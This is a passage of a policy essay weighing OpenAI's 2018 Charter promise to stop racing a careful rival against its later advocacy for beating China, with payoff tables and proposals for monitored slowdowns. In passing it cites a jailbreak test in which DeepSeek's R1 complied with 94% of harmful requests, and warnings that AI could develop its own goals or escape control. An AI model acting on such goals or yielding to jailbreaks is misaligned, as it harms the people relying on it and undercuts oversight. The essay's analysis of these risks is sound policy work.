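OpenAI also supported state laws on frontier safety in California and New York, and a similar measure in Illinois, as a step towards the federal framework. It praised their requirements for public reporting, whistleblower protection and enforceable accountability. This was a clear change from its 2025 complaints about state regulation, though OpenAI did not ask for a power to block dangerous models.

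On infrastructure, OpenAI still wanted predictable taxes and incentives, but it put more emphasis on communities near its data centres. It promised to pay its own energy costs and supported rules that make data centres cover the electricity costs they create. The agenda does not include the 2025 target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

The list also leaves out China, export controls and copyright. OpenAI said it was not exhaustive, so the omissions don't prove that the company had abandoned its earlier requests. Lehane was still talking about lasting American leadership in September. But in 2025 OpenAI had used competition with China to justify almost everything it asked for, and in June 2026 it presented a full domestic agenda without that argument.

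### The two commitments compared

| | The Charter's promise, 2018 | OpenAI's proposals, June to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who slows down | OpenAI | Every leading developer, including the one in front |
| On what condition | A value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first | Models approach an agreed level of capability before safeguards are good enough |
| What happens to competition | OpenAI stops competing with that project and helps it | Developers keep competing below the limit |
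| Who checks | OpenAI, by default | Undecided; suggestions include auditors, governments and an international body |
| Is China included? | The Charter names no country | Yes, in the May proposal and the suggested Trump–Xi agreement; the November commitment is for "every frontier lab" |
| When it ends | The Charter has no rule | Limits rise as safeguards and people's own abilities improve |

The new condition is about the models, so developers would not have to make two of the hardest judgments in the Charter: which of them is ahead, and whether a rival's aims are good enough. Careless and careful developers would also face the same limit.

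OpenAI could keep its original promise if just one other developer cooperated, whereas a shared slowdown needs several companies to agree, and probably governments too. Oreskovic notes that AI executives think a coordinated slowdown would need government consent to avoid breaking American antitrust law. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" without government support.

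### Why wait for the others?

A simple game shows why a company might refuse to slow down alone but agree to slow down if a rival does too. Suppose OpenAI and one rival each choose whether to slow down or race. The table lists OpenAI's payoff first. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI slows down** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **OpenAI races** | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

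If OpenAI promises to slow down whatever happens, the rival gets 8 by slowing down too and 10 by racing, so it races and OpenAI gets 0. If OpenAI instead promises to slow down only if the rival does, and can see what the rival is doing, the rival can no longer get 10. It gets 8 if it slows down and 4 if it races, so it slows down. Both companies do better than they would in a race.

This works only if OpenAI can detect cheating. Suppose the rival races in secret, and inspectors have a probability *q* of catching it in time for OpenAI to race too. The rival's expected payoff from cheating is 4*q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 10 − 6*q*. That is less than the 8 it gets from keeping to the agreement only if *q* is above one-third. A penalty of 2 for getting caught would lower that threshold to one-quarter. With no inspectors, *q* is zero and the rival does better by cheating.

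Conditional promises can also fail if everyone waits for everyone else. If two companies each say "I will slow down if you do", they can both slow down or both keep racing without breaking their promises. They need a common starting date, or one of them has to go first.

The Charter's promise depends on a different number in the table, OpenAI's payoff for stopping while its rival continues. If OpenAI values a careful rival's success enough to raise that payoff from 0 to 6, stopping is better than a race, which is worth only 4, even if the rival does not slow down in return. The 2026 proposals could work even between companies that would hate to see each other win, as long as they can check each other's behaviour.

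Pachocki similarly distinguishes in his essay between what one company should do and what they should all do. He wrote that OpenAI was focusing its research on AI that improves itself because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. But he stressed that this did not mean he thought greatly accelerating such research was "the right collective action".

### Altman's three routes

Altman reportedly discussed the same problem with OpenAI's staff in October. The Information published an account of the meeting on 19 October, citing two people who knew what he had said. The Chinese news site Huxiu summarised it in 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026). Altman described three routes:

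- **An international agency:** This would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers could continue their research but would have to accept inspections and safety limits once their models reached a certain level.
- **A merger:** The main laboratories would combine, or do their most advanced work through one institution that supplied models to the countries taking part. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.
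- **One dominant company:** A single developer would get so far ahead that it could stop its rivals from obtaining computing power. Altman called this the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had used destroying the world's AI chips as an extreme example but wrote that he did not actually recommend it.

Altman preferred the agency and thought having a dominant company was a very bad idea. He had supported an agency of this kind since at least May 2023, when he, Brockman and Sutskever suggested one with the power to inspect advanced systems and require audits. He now also wanted OpenAI to decide within a year which route to push for.

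The merger is the closest of the three to the Charter, since OpenAI would stop competing and work with its former rivals. Hassabis's own proposal in July was much milder. He suggested a standards body to which companies could voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release.

Altman also said that OpenAI could not fall behind its competitors while it waited for everyone to agree. This seems to conflict with his statement to the Security Council a month earlier, reported by Stanciuc, that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. The two statements could both be true if OpenAI will accept short pauses for particular dangers but not a lasting loss of position. The Charter's promise would require such a loss. If The Information's account is right, Altman was unwilling in October to plan for one, at least while a broader agreement remained possible.

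### Limits without numbers

Critics quickly pointed out gaps in the November proposal. Constantin noted that it had no first limit, no one to check compliance, and no consequence for a laboratory that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, who writes a newsletter on learning and technology, called it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

Downes is right about the proposal as it stood, but a limit that changes can still constrain developers. A rule that requires developers to pass a monitoring test before training a more capable model would stop any developer that failed. Altman and Brockman suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor their models, but no laboratory could fail to meet that threshold without a number and an agreed test.

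A slowdown would be hard to verify even with a number. SiliconANGLE pointed out that inspectors can examine aircraft and nuclear plants, but developers train models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into. The 2023 proposal's partial answer was to track computing power and energy use. Large training runs need a lot of both, so they would be hard to hide completely. But tracking would be less useful if developers could get the same capability from less computing power.

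OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also reportedly planning an American industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, for late 2026 or early 2027. It would support independent assessors inside the companies and help set up incident reporting. According to Huxiu, the companies were still arguing about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. A body the companies control might be good at finding problems but would have trouble punishing the companies that founded it.

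### Will China pause?

Bessent objected that the United States cannot pause because China won't. As Curi and colleagues reported, he added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters".

This is a good argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but OpenAI was not proposing one. Altman's suggested agreement would bind both countries and include oversight of each. If Bessent is right about China's intentions, there will be no agreement and neither country will have to slow down. But he may be wrong. A Chinese government that expected American companies to race regardless would have little reason to pause, so its behaviour so far is weak evidence of how it would respond to a verifiable offer.

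American companies might be able to agree among themselves on delays of a few weeks without China. CAISI estimated in June that the best Chinese model it tested was about six months behind. On 30 November, according to Faisal, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next models by at least six weeks, which is a little under a quarter of that lead. A six-month pause would use up all of it. Bessent's argument therefore becomes much stronger as the delays get longer or more frequent.

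The more immediate obstacle may be in Washington. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that Trump said the United States "rejects" global governance of AI. He might accept an agreement between two governments more readily than a new international agency, which could be one reason Altman suggested a one-page agreement signed by two presidents.

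### Words and lobbying

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, doubted that the companies meant what they said. He wrote in a post quoted by Curi and colleagues that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite.

OpenAI's history gives him some support. The company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and asked for relief from state safety rules in 2025. OpenAI could reply that its June agenda endorsed enforceable state laws, including New York's, and that it had never donated to a super PAC. Both replies are reasonable, but a company can more easily endorse rules it already has to follow than support new ones that would slow it down.

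A better test is whether OpenAI's lobbyists support a law that could stop OpenAI. Huxiu reports that Anthropic had given legislators a draft that would let the Commerce Department intervene in the training or use of models that could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure 50 people. Faisal noted that Altman and Brockman, by contrast, did not mention a role for government in their November post.

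## Can the promise and the race advocacy be reconciled?

The promise and the race advocacy are mostly compatible on paper. OpenAI can promise to help a careful rival that gets close to AGI first and also want the United States to stay ahead of China, because the rivals most likely to qualify are American. They are less compatible in practice. OpenAI made the promise so that developers would have time for safety precautions. A national lead provides that time only if American companies stop racing one another, and OpenAI did not make that one of its main requests in 2024 and 2025. Its requests for relief from state safety laws are the hardest to reconcile with the Charter.

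### Logic, purpose and effect

The promise and the race advocacy are logically compatible because OpenAI could act on both. If Anthropic got close to AGI first, for example, OpenAI could keep its promise by ending its competition with Anthropic and sending it staff and computers, which would probably increase the American lead over China. The two positions conflict only if a Chinese project qualifies for help, because OpenAI would then have to assist a project that it had urged the government to beat. OpenAI's March 2025 export proposal, if adopted, would probably also have made that help illegal, since it barred China from "democratic AI" with no exception for such a project.

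The promise and the race advocacy have overlapping but different purposes. In the Charter, OpenAI worried about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". In 2024 Altman worried mainly about who would control AI, and he told Axios that the democratic world needed "to win here". OpenAI also addressed control in the Charter, where it promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. But taking time for safety and winning the race can require opposite decisions. If a model needs three more months of tests and a Chinese rival is two months behind, OpenAI might have to choose between finishing the tests and skipping some to stay ahead.

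Even if the promise and the race advocacy are logically compatible, the advocacy can undermine the promise in practice. If it makes companies and governments hurry, it leaves less of the time that the promise was meant to protect. There are four good arguments that the positions are compatible, but most of them are better at showing logical consistency than at resolving this practical problem.

### Would a Chinese project be value-aligned?

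The simplest argument that the two are compatible is that OpenAI promised to help only value-aligned, safety-conscious projects. If a project led by the Chinese Communist Party would not aim for AGI to benefit everyone, the promise leaves OpenAI free to compete with it.

One principle of democratic AI in OpenAI's March 2025 submission was to stop governments from using AI to amass power and control their citizens. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives reasons to think that the Chinese Communist Party would not meet this standard. It describes the Party's use of facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications in Xinjiang. It also argues that repression has always needed human enforcers, and that powerful AI may remove that limit.

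This argument is good when applied to a project that the Party runs, but weaker when applied to every Chinese company, because the Charter's conditions apply to projects, not countries. OpenAI would have a stronger argument if it relied on the Charter's "safety-conscious" condition. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly harmful requests when a well-known jailbreaking method was used, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but the figures are specific enough to check. A Chinese laboratory could also improve its figures, whereas more safety testing would not have moved it out of the bottom tier of OpenAI's export plan.

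An American project would not automatically meet the promise's conditions either. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence that gave them a decisive military advantage would also have that advantage over everyone else in their own country. A company or a part of the security services could then escape democratic checks, so a project begun to defend democracy might end it.

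The main objection to this argument is that the risk the Charter describes does not depend on who the rival is. If OpenAI skipped three months of tests to beat a Chinese state project, it would lose as much testing as if it skipped them to beat Google.

OpenAI could reply that withdrawing would not bring the tests back if the rival was careless. That shows that OpenAI need not stop for such a rival, but OpenAI would need a further argument to justify going faster.

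### Is China racing to build AGI?

In March 2025, Lehane wrote in a single sentence that American AI was approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. China's 2030 goal is to lead the world in AI, which it could do without building AGI, though a reader of Lehane's sentence could easily conclude that China was racing to AGI. Whether it is also doing that is disputed, and the answer seems to differ between its government and its companies.

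Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. They found no sign of a major state project to build it. In their view, the real race to AGI was between American companies, which used the fear of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. One of their examples was OpenAI's warning that without access to copyrighted data, "America loses". Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly describes officials who want AI in every part of the economy, in forms they can monitor and steer.

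ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* set out the evidence from early 2025 as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Believer pointed out that China's top leaders had called in 2023 for the development of AGI. The Skeptic answered that the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that a later article in the party press explained it that way. The "AGI" projects funded by a ministry involved data centres with just 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The Bank of China had announced about $28 billion a year for AI, but this covered the whole industry, including robots and new materials. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case, especially about the government, but warned that the situation could change.

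It has changed somewhat for the companies. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports that a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist Thompson interviewed, said Chinese companies were more serious about AGI than most people believed, though he called himself an outlier. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, adds that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

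The critics are therefore probably still right about the government, but their case about the companies is getting weaker. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still concluded in October that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

OpenAI can still reasonably want a lead over China, because one of these companies might succeed. But Chorzempa also said that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow American work on alignment and security. If the American laboratories slowed down, the Chinese ones might have less to copy and slow down too, at least for a while, whereas a state-run crash program would be much less likely to slow.

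### Does a lead buy time?

The second argument for combining the positions is that a national lead gives developers time for precautions. If the United States is a year ahead, its laboratories can spend some of that year on safety and still finish first. This argument is sound only if the United States can keep its lead, developers would use it for safety, and a large lead would not create worse dangers.

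Anthropic makes the fullest case that a large lead over China would make AI development safer. In a close race, it argues, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It believes that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also argues that a large lead would improve the prospects for safety talks with China.

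Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* is more pessimistic about keeping a lead. It says the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening export controls. CAISI's June 2026 estimate was about six months, so the size of the lead is uncertain by a factor of at least two. OpenAI's record of using its own lead for safety is mixed.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubted that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cited the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, but the passage he quoted is about the number of teams. When the teams in that model know one another's capabilities, a larger gap makes the leader more careful, which supports Anthropic's view. Ding argued more convincingly that stricter chip controls would make China less willing to cooperate on safety. He accepted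 that the controls might still be worthwhile but thought Anthropic should have acknowledged this drawback.

A large lead could also be dangerous in itself. If superintelligence would let one country overpower the other's military, Katzke and Futerman argue, the country that is behind has reason to attack before its rival finishes. They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of this:

- The other country does not understand what is at stake, in which case there is no race to win.
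- The leader works in secret, which is unlikely to succeed with a project that needs so many chips and so much power.
- The other country thinks it might still win, so the race is very close and the time for safety "would be completely absent".

Rendall and colleagues think war is less likely than this suggests. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and they still expect a race to make a crisis over the island more dangerous.

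Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on superintelligence being militarily decisive. Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson that nuclear security specialists find this hard to believe. If the specialists are right, holding a lead is safer, but coming second is also less disastrous. The case for racing is strongest if superintelligence would be decisive, but racing is also most dangerous then.

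### Six months abroad, one month at home

Even a safe and lasting national lead might not give any single company much time. Suppose an American laboratory, A, is six months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory but only one month ahead of an American rival, B, which puts B five months ahead of China. Assume also that any laboratory that does not pause keeps advancing at the same speed.

| What the American laboratories do | Time for safety work | What ends it |
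|---|---|---|
| A pauses alone | 1 month | B catches up with A |
| A and B pause together | 5 months | China catches up with B |
| B stops competing and joins A, which pauses | 6 months | China catches up with A |
| A pauses alone after the lead over China grows to 18 months | 1 month | B catches up with A |

A can spend only one month on safety alone without losing first place. Export controls that tripled the lead over China would not change that. To use the rest of the lead over China, A and B have to cooperate, either by pausing together or by combining their work as OpenAI promised in its Charter. Even then, a third American laboratory that was three months behind A and refused to pause would catch up with A after three months.

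A could also slow down without stopping. If it moved a fifth of its effort to safety and its progress fell by a fifth, it would lose one month of its lead every five months. B would catch up after five months, but China would take 30 months to do so.

The example also shows that the two positions could support each other. For someone who only wants the United States to beat China, it does not matter whether A or B is in front, because B is also five months ahead of China. OpenAI's concern about China should therefore have made it more willing to give way to a careful American rival. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI asked the government to protect the national lead. It could also have asked the government to let American companies share that lead, for example by allowing them to agree on pauses without breaking antitrust law.

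OpenAI might reply that one month is too much to give up if AI systems are about to speed up their own development. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes how this belief affects American arguments about China: if automating AI research is decisive, whoever starts first wins. But a month's delay would matter just as much against B, which is much closer than China. The belief makes cooperation at home more valuable but harder to arrange. OpenAI moved toward such cooperation in 2026, when its researchers helped shape a letter calling for tools to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

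### The Charter's demand for leadership

A third argument is that much of the race advocacy was necessary for OpenAI to follow its own Charter, which says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. Staying there requires chips, electricity and data centres, and OpenAI needs the government's help to get enough of them quickly.

This reconciliation works fairly well for infrastructure. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it expected to need substantial resources, so readers had reason to expect that it would ask for power plants.

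The objection is that the Charter says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge, while the advocacy was for the United States to win a race. Several developers in several countries can be at the cutting edge at once. OpenAI also wanted to be there only to influence how AGI affects society, and its promise to stop competing limits how far it would pursue that position.

OpenAI could answer that the two kinds of leadership go together. If Chinese laboratories moved two years ahead, OpenAI would no longer be at the cutting edge. This is true, but OpenAI could stay at the cutting edge by keeping level with them. The Charter's goal of being there does not require the rest of the world to use American systems, and it does not support the export tiers or the relief from state laws.

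### A company's promise and a government's policy

OpenAI could argue that its two positions concern different actors. The Charter governs what OpenAI does, while the race advocacy was advice about what the United States should do. A government has to consider war, espionage and surveillance, which a company cannot address by helping a competitor. On this view, OpenAI could promise to stop competing with another developer and still want the United States to lead China in AI.

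The distinction is real, but lobbying is also part of OpenAI's conduct. In the Charter, the company promised to act in humanity's best interests throughout AGI's development, and it made no exception for what it told governments. It also wrote that policy and safety advocacy "alone would be insufficient", which implies that advocacy was part of its plan to carry out its mission.

OpenAI's lobbying is easier to defend legally than under its Charter. Its directors must put the mission first on safety and security issues, but Not For Private Gain criticized this duty for not explicitly covering lobbying. The directors may therefore be free to weigh shareholders' interests when deciding what to ask Congress for. The company could then lobby for a race without breaking a legal duty, but that would not make the lobbying consistent with the Charter.

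### Can talk of a race speed it up?

Race advocacy could undermine the promise even if OpenAI never has to carry it out. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice facing the United States and China as a trust dilemma, in which each prefers that both hold back and races only because it expects the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would rather race whatever the other does.

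In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their argument requires reading the other payoffs as 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. If *p* is the probability that the other country holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for racing. A country should therefore hold back if *p* is above one-ninth, which means it needs only a little trust in the other country.

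Now suppose leaders come to believe that winning alone would be worth 9. Racing is then worth 1 + 8*p*, and a country should hold back only if *p* is above one-half. Talk of a race can discourage restraint. A claim that whoever wins AI will control the future makes winning look more valuable, and a public campaign to make sure America prevails gives China less reason to expect restraint. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue more hopefully in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, but Sheehan thinks the prisoner's dilemma is real.

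There is little direct evidence that OpenAI's words changed anything in China. Some people there use similar language. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reports on a Chinese academic who thinks China cannot afford to lose. But China set its 2030 goal years before OpenAI's campaign. American products may also alarm people there more than American rhetoric does. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who, after seeing what the company's Mythos Preview model could do, wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun.

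Talk of a race has not made cooperation impossible. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's record of their meeting gives little detail. Days earlier, an article in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal had warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown.

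### "No third option" and a global community

In the Charter, OpenAI said it sought "to create a global community working together to address AGI's global challenges". Six years later, Altman wrote that the world had to choose between democratic and authoritarian AI and that "there is no third option". In ChinAI, Ding criticises Anthropic for offering a similar choice between two futures, which he calls a false dichotomy.

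Altman's claim is easier to defend if it means only that someone will set the rules for AI and that democracies should do it. He also asked for a dialogue with China in the same op-ed, so he had not given up on cooperation. But focusing on who sets the rules leaves out the danger of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues count this as a third danger of racing, after losing to a rival and starting a war, and Altman acknowledged it in 2026.

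Some policies also fall between racing China and trusting it. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026), who presented the Charter to Congress in 2018, describes a proposal by the research organisation RAND for the United States to protect its advantage in AI while building the technology to verify possible agreements. OpenAI's March 2025 submission would have fitted the Charter much better if it had included a similar proposal.

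### Relief from state safety laws

The Charter is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's request for relief from state rules on advanced models. The best argument that they are compatible is that 50 sets of rules would waste safety staff's time, and that federal experts with classified information would run better tests. But that argument supports a single national standard, whereas OpenAI proposed a voluntary programme. OpenAI also asked for protection from liability, although its principles of democratic AI in the same submission included holding developers accountable when they broke safety standards.

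Anthropic warned that a close race with China could make governments reluctant to regulate AI, and it wanted a bigger lead partly for that reason. OpenAI shared the fear of a close race but cited the race's closeness to the government as a reason for lighter rules. Anthropic's position is much easier to reconcile with the Charter because it treats the lead as a way to make room for precautions. OpenAI has since supported some state safety laws, so its advocacy conflicted most with the Charter in 2025.

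The table compares the Charter with what OpenAI and its leaders said in 2024 and 2025.

| The Charter, 2018 | OpenAI's position, 2024–2025 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will stop competing with a suitable project that comes close to AGI first, and help it | The United States should stay ahead of China | Consistent | The projects most likely to qualify are American, and helping one would preserve the national lead |
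| The promise applies to any value-aligned, safety-conscious project | China and its closest partners should have no access to democratic AI | Contradictory | The ban had no exception for a Chinese project that qualified, so OpenAI could not have followed both |
| OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI | The government should speed up power plants and data centres | Consistent | OpenAI needs them to stay there, and said in 2018 that it would need substantial resources |
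| OpenAI will avoid enabling uses of AI that unduly concentrate power | Authoritarian governments should not control AI | Consistent | Both aim to prevent the abuse of power, though an American winner would need limits too |
| A late race might leave no time for adequate precautions | American-led AI should prevail | In tension | A national lead gives developers more time only if American laboratories share it |
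| OpenAI seeks a global community to address AGI's challenges | "There is no third option" | In tension | Altman divided the world into two sides but still asked for a dialogue with China |
| Developers need time for adequate precautions | Companies should get relief from state safety rules and protection from liability | In tension | One national standard could save time, but OpenAI proposed no binding rule to replace the state laws |
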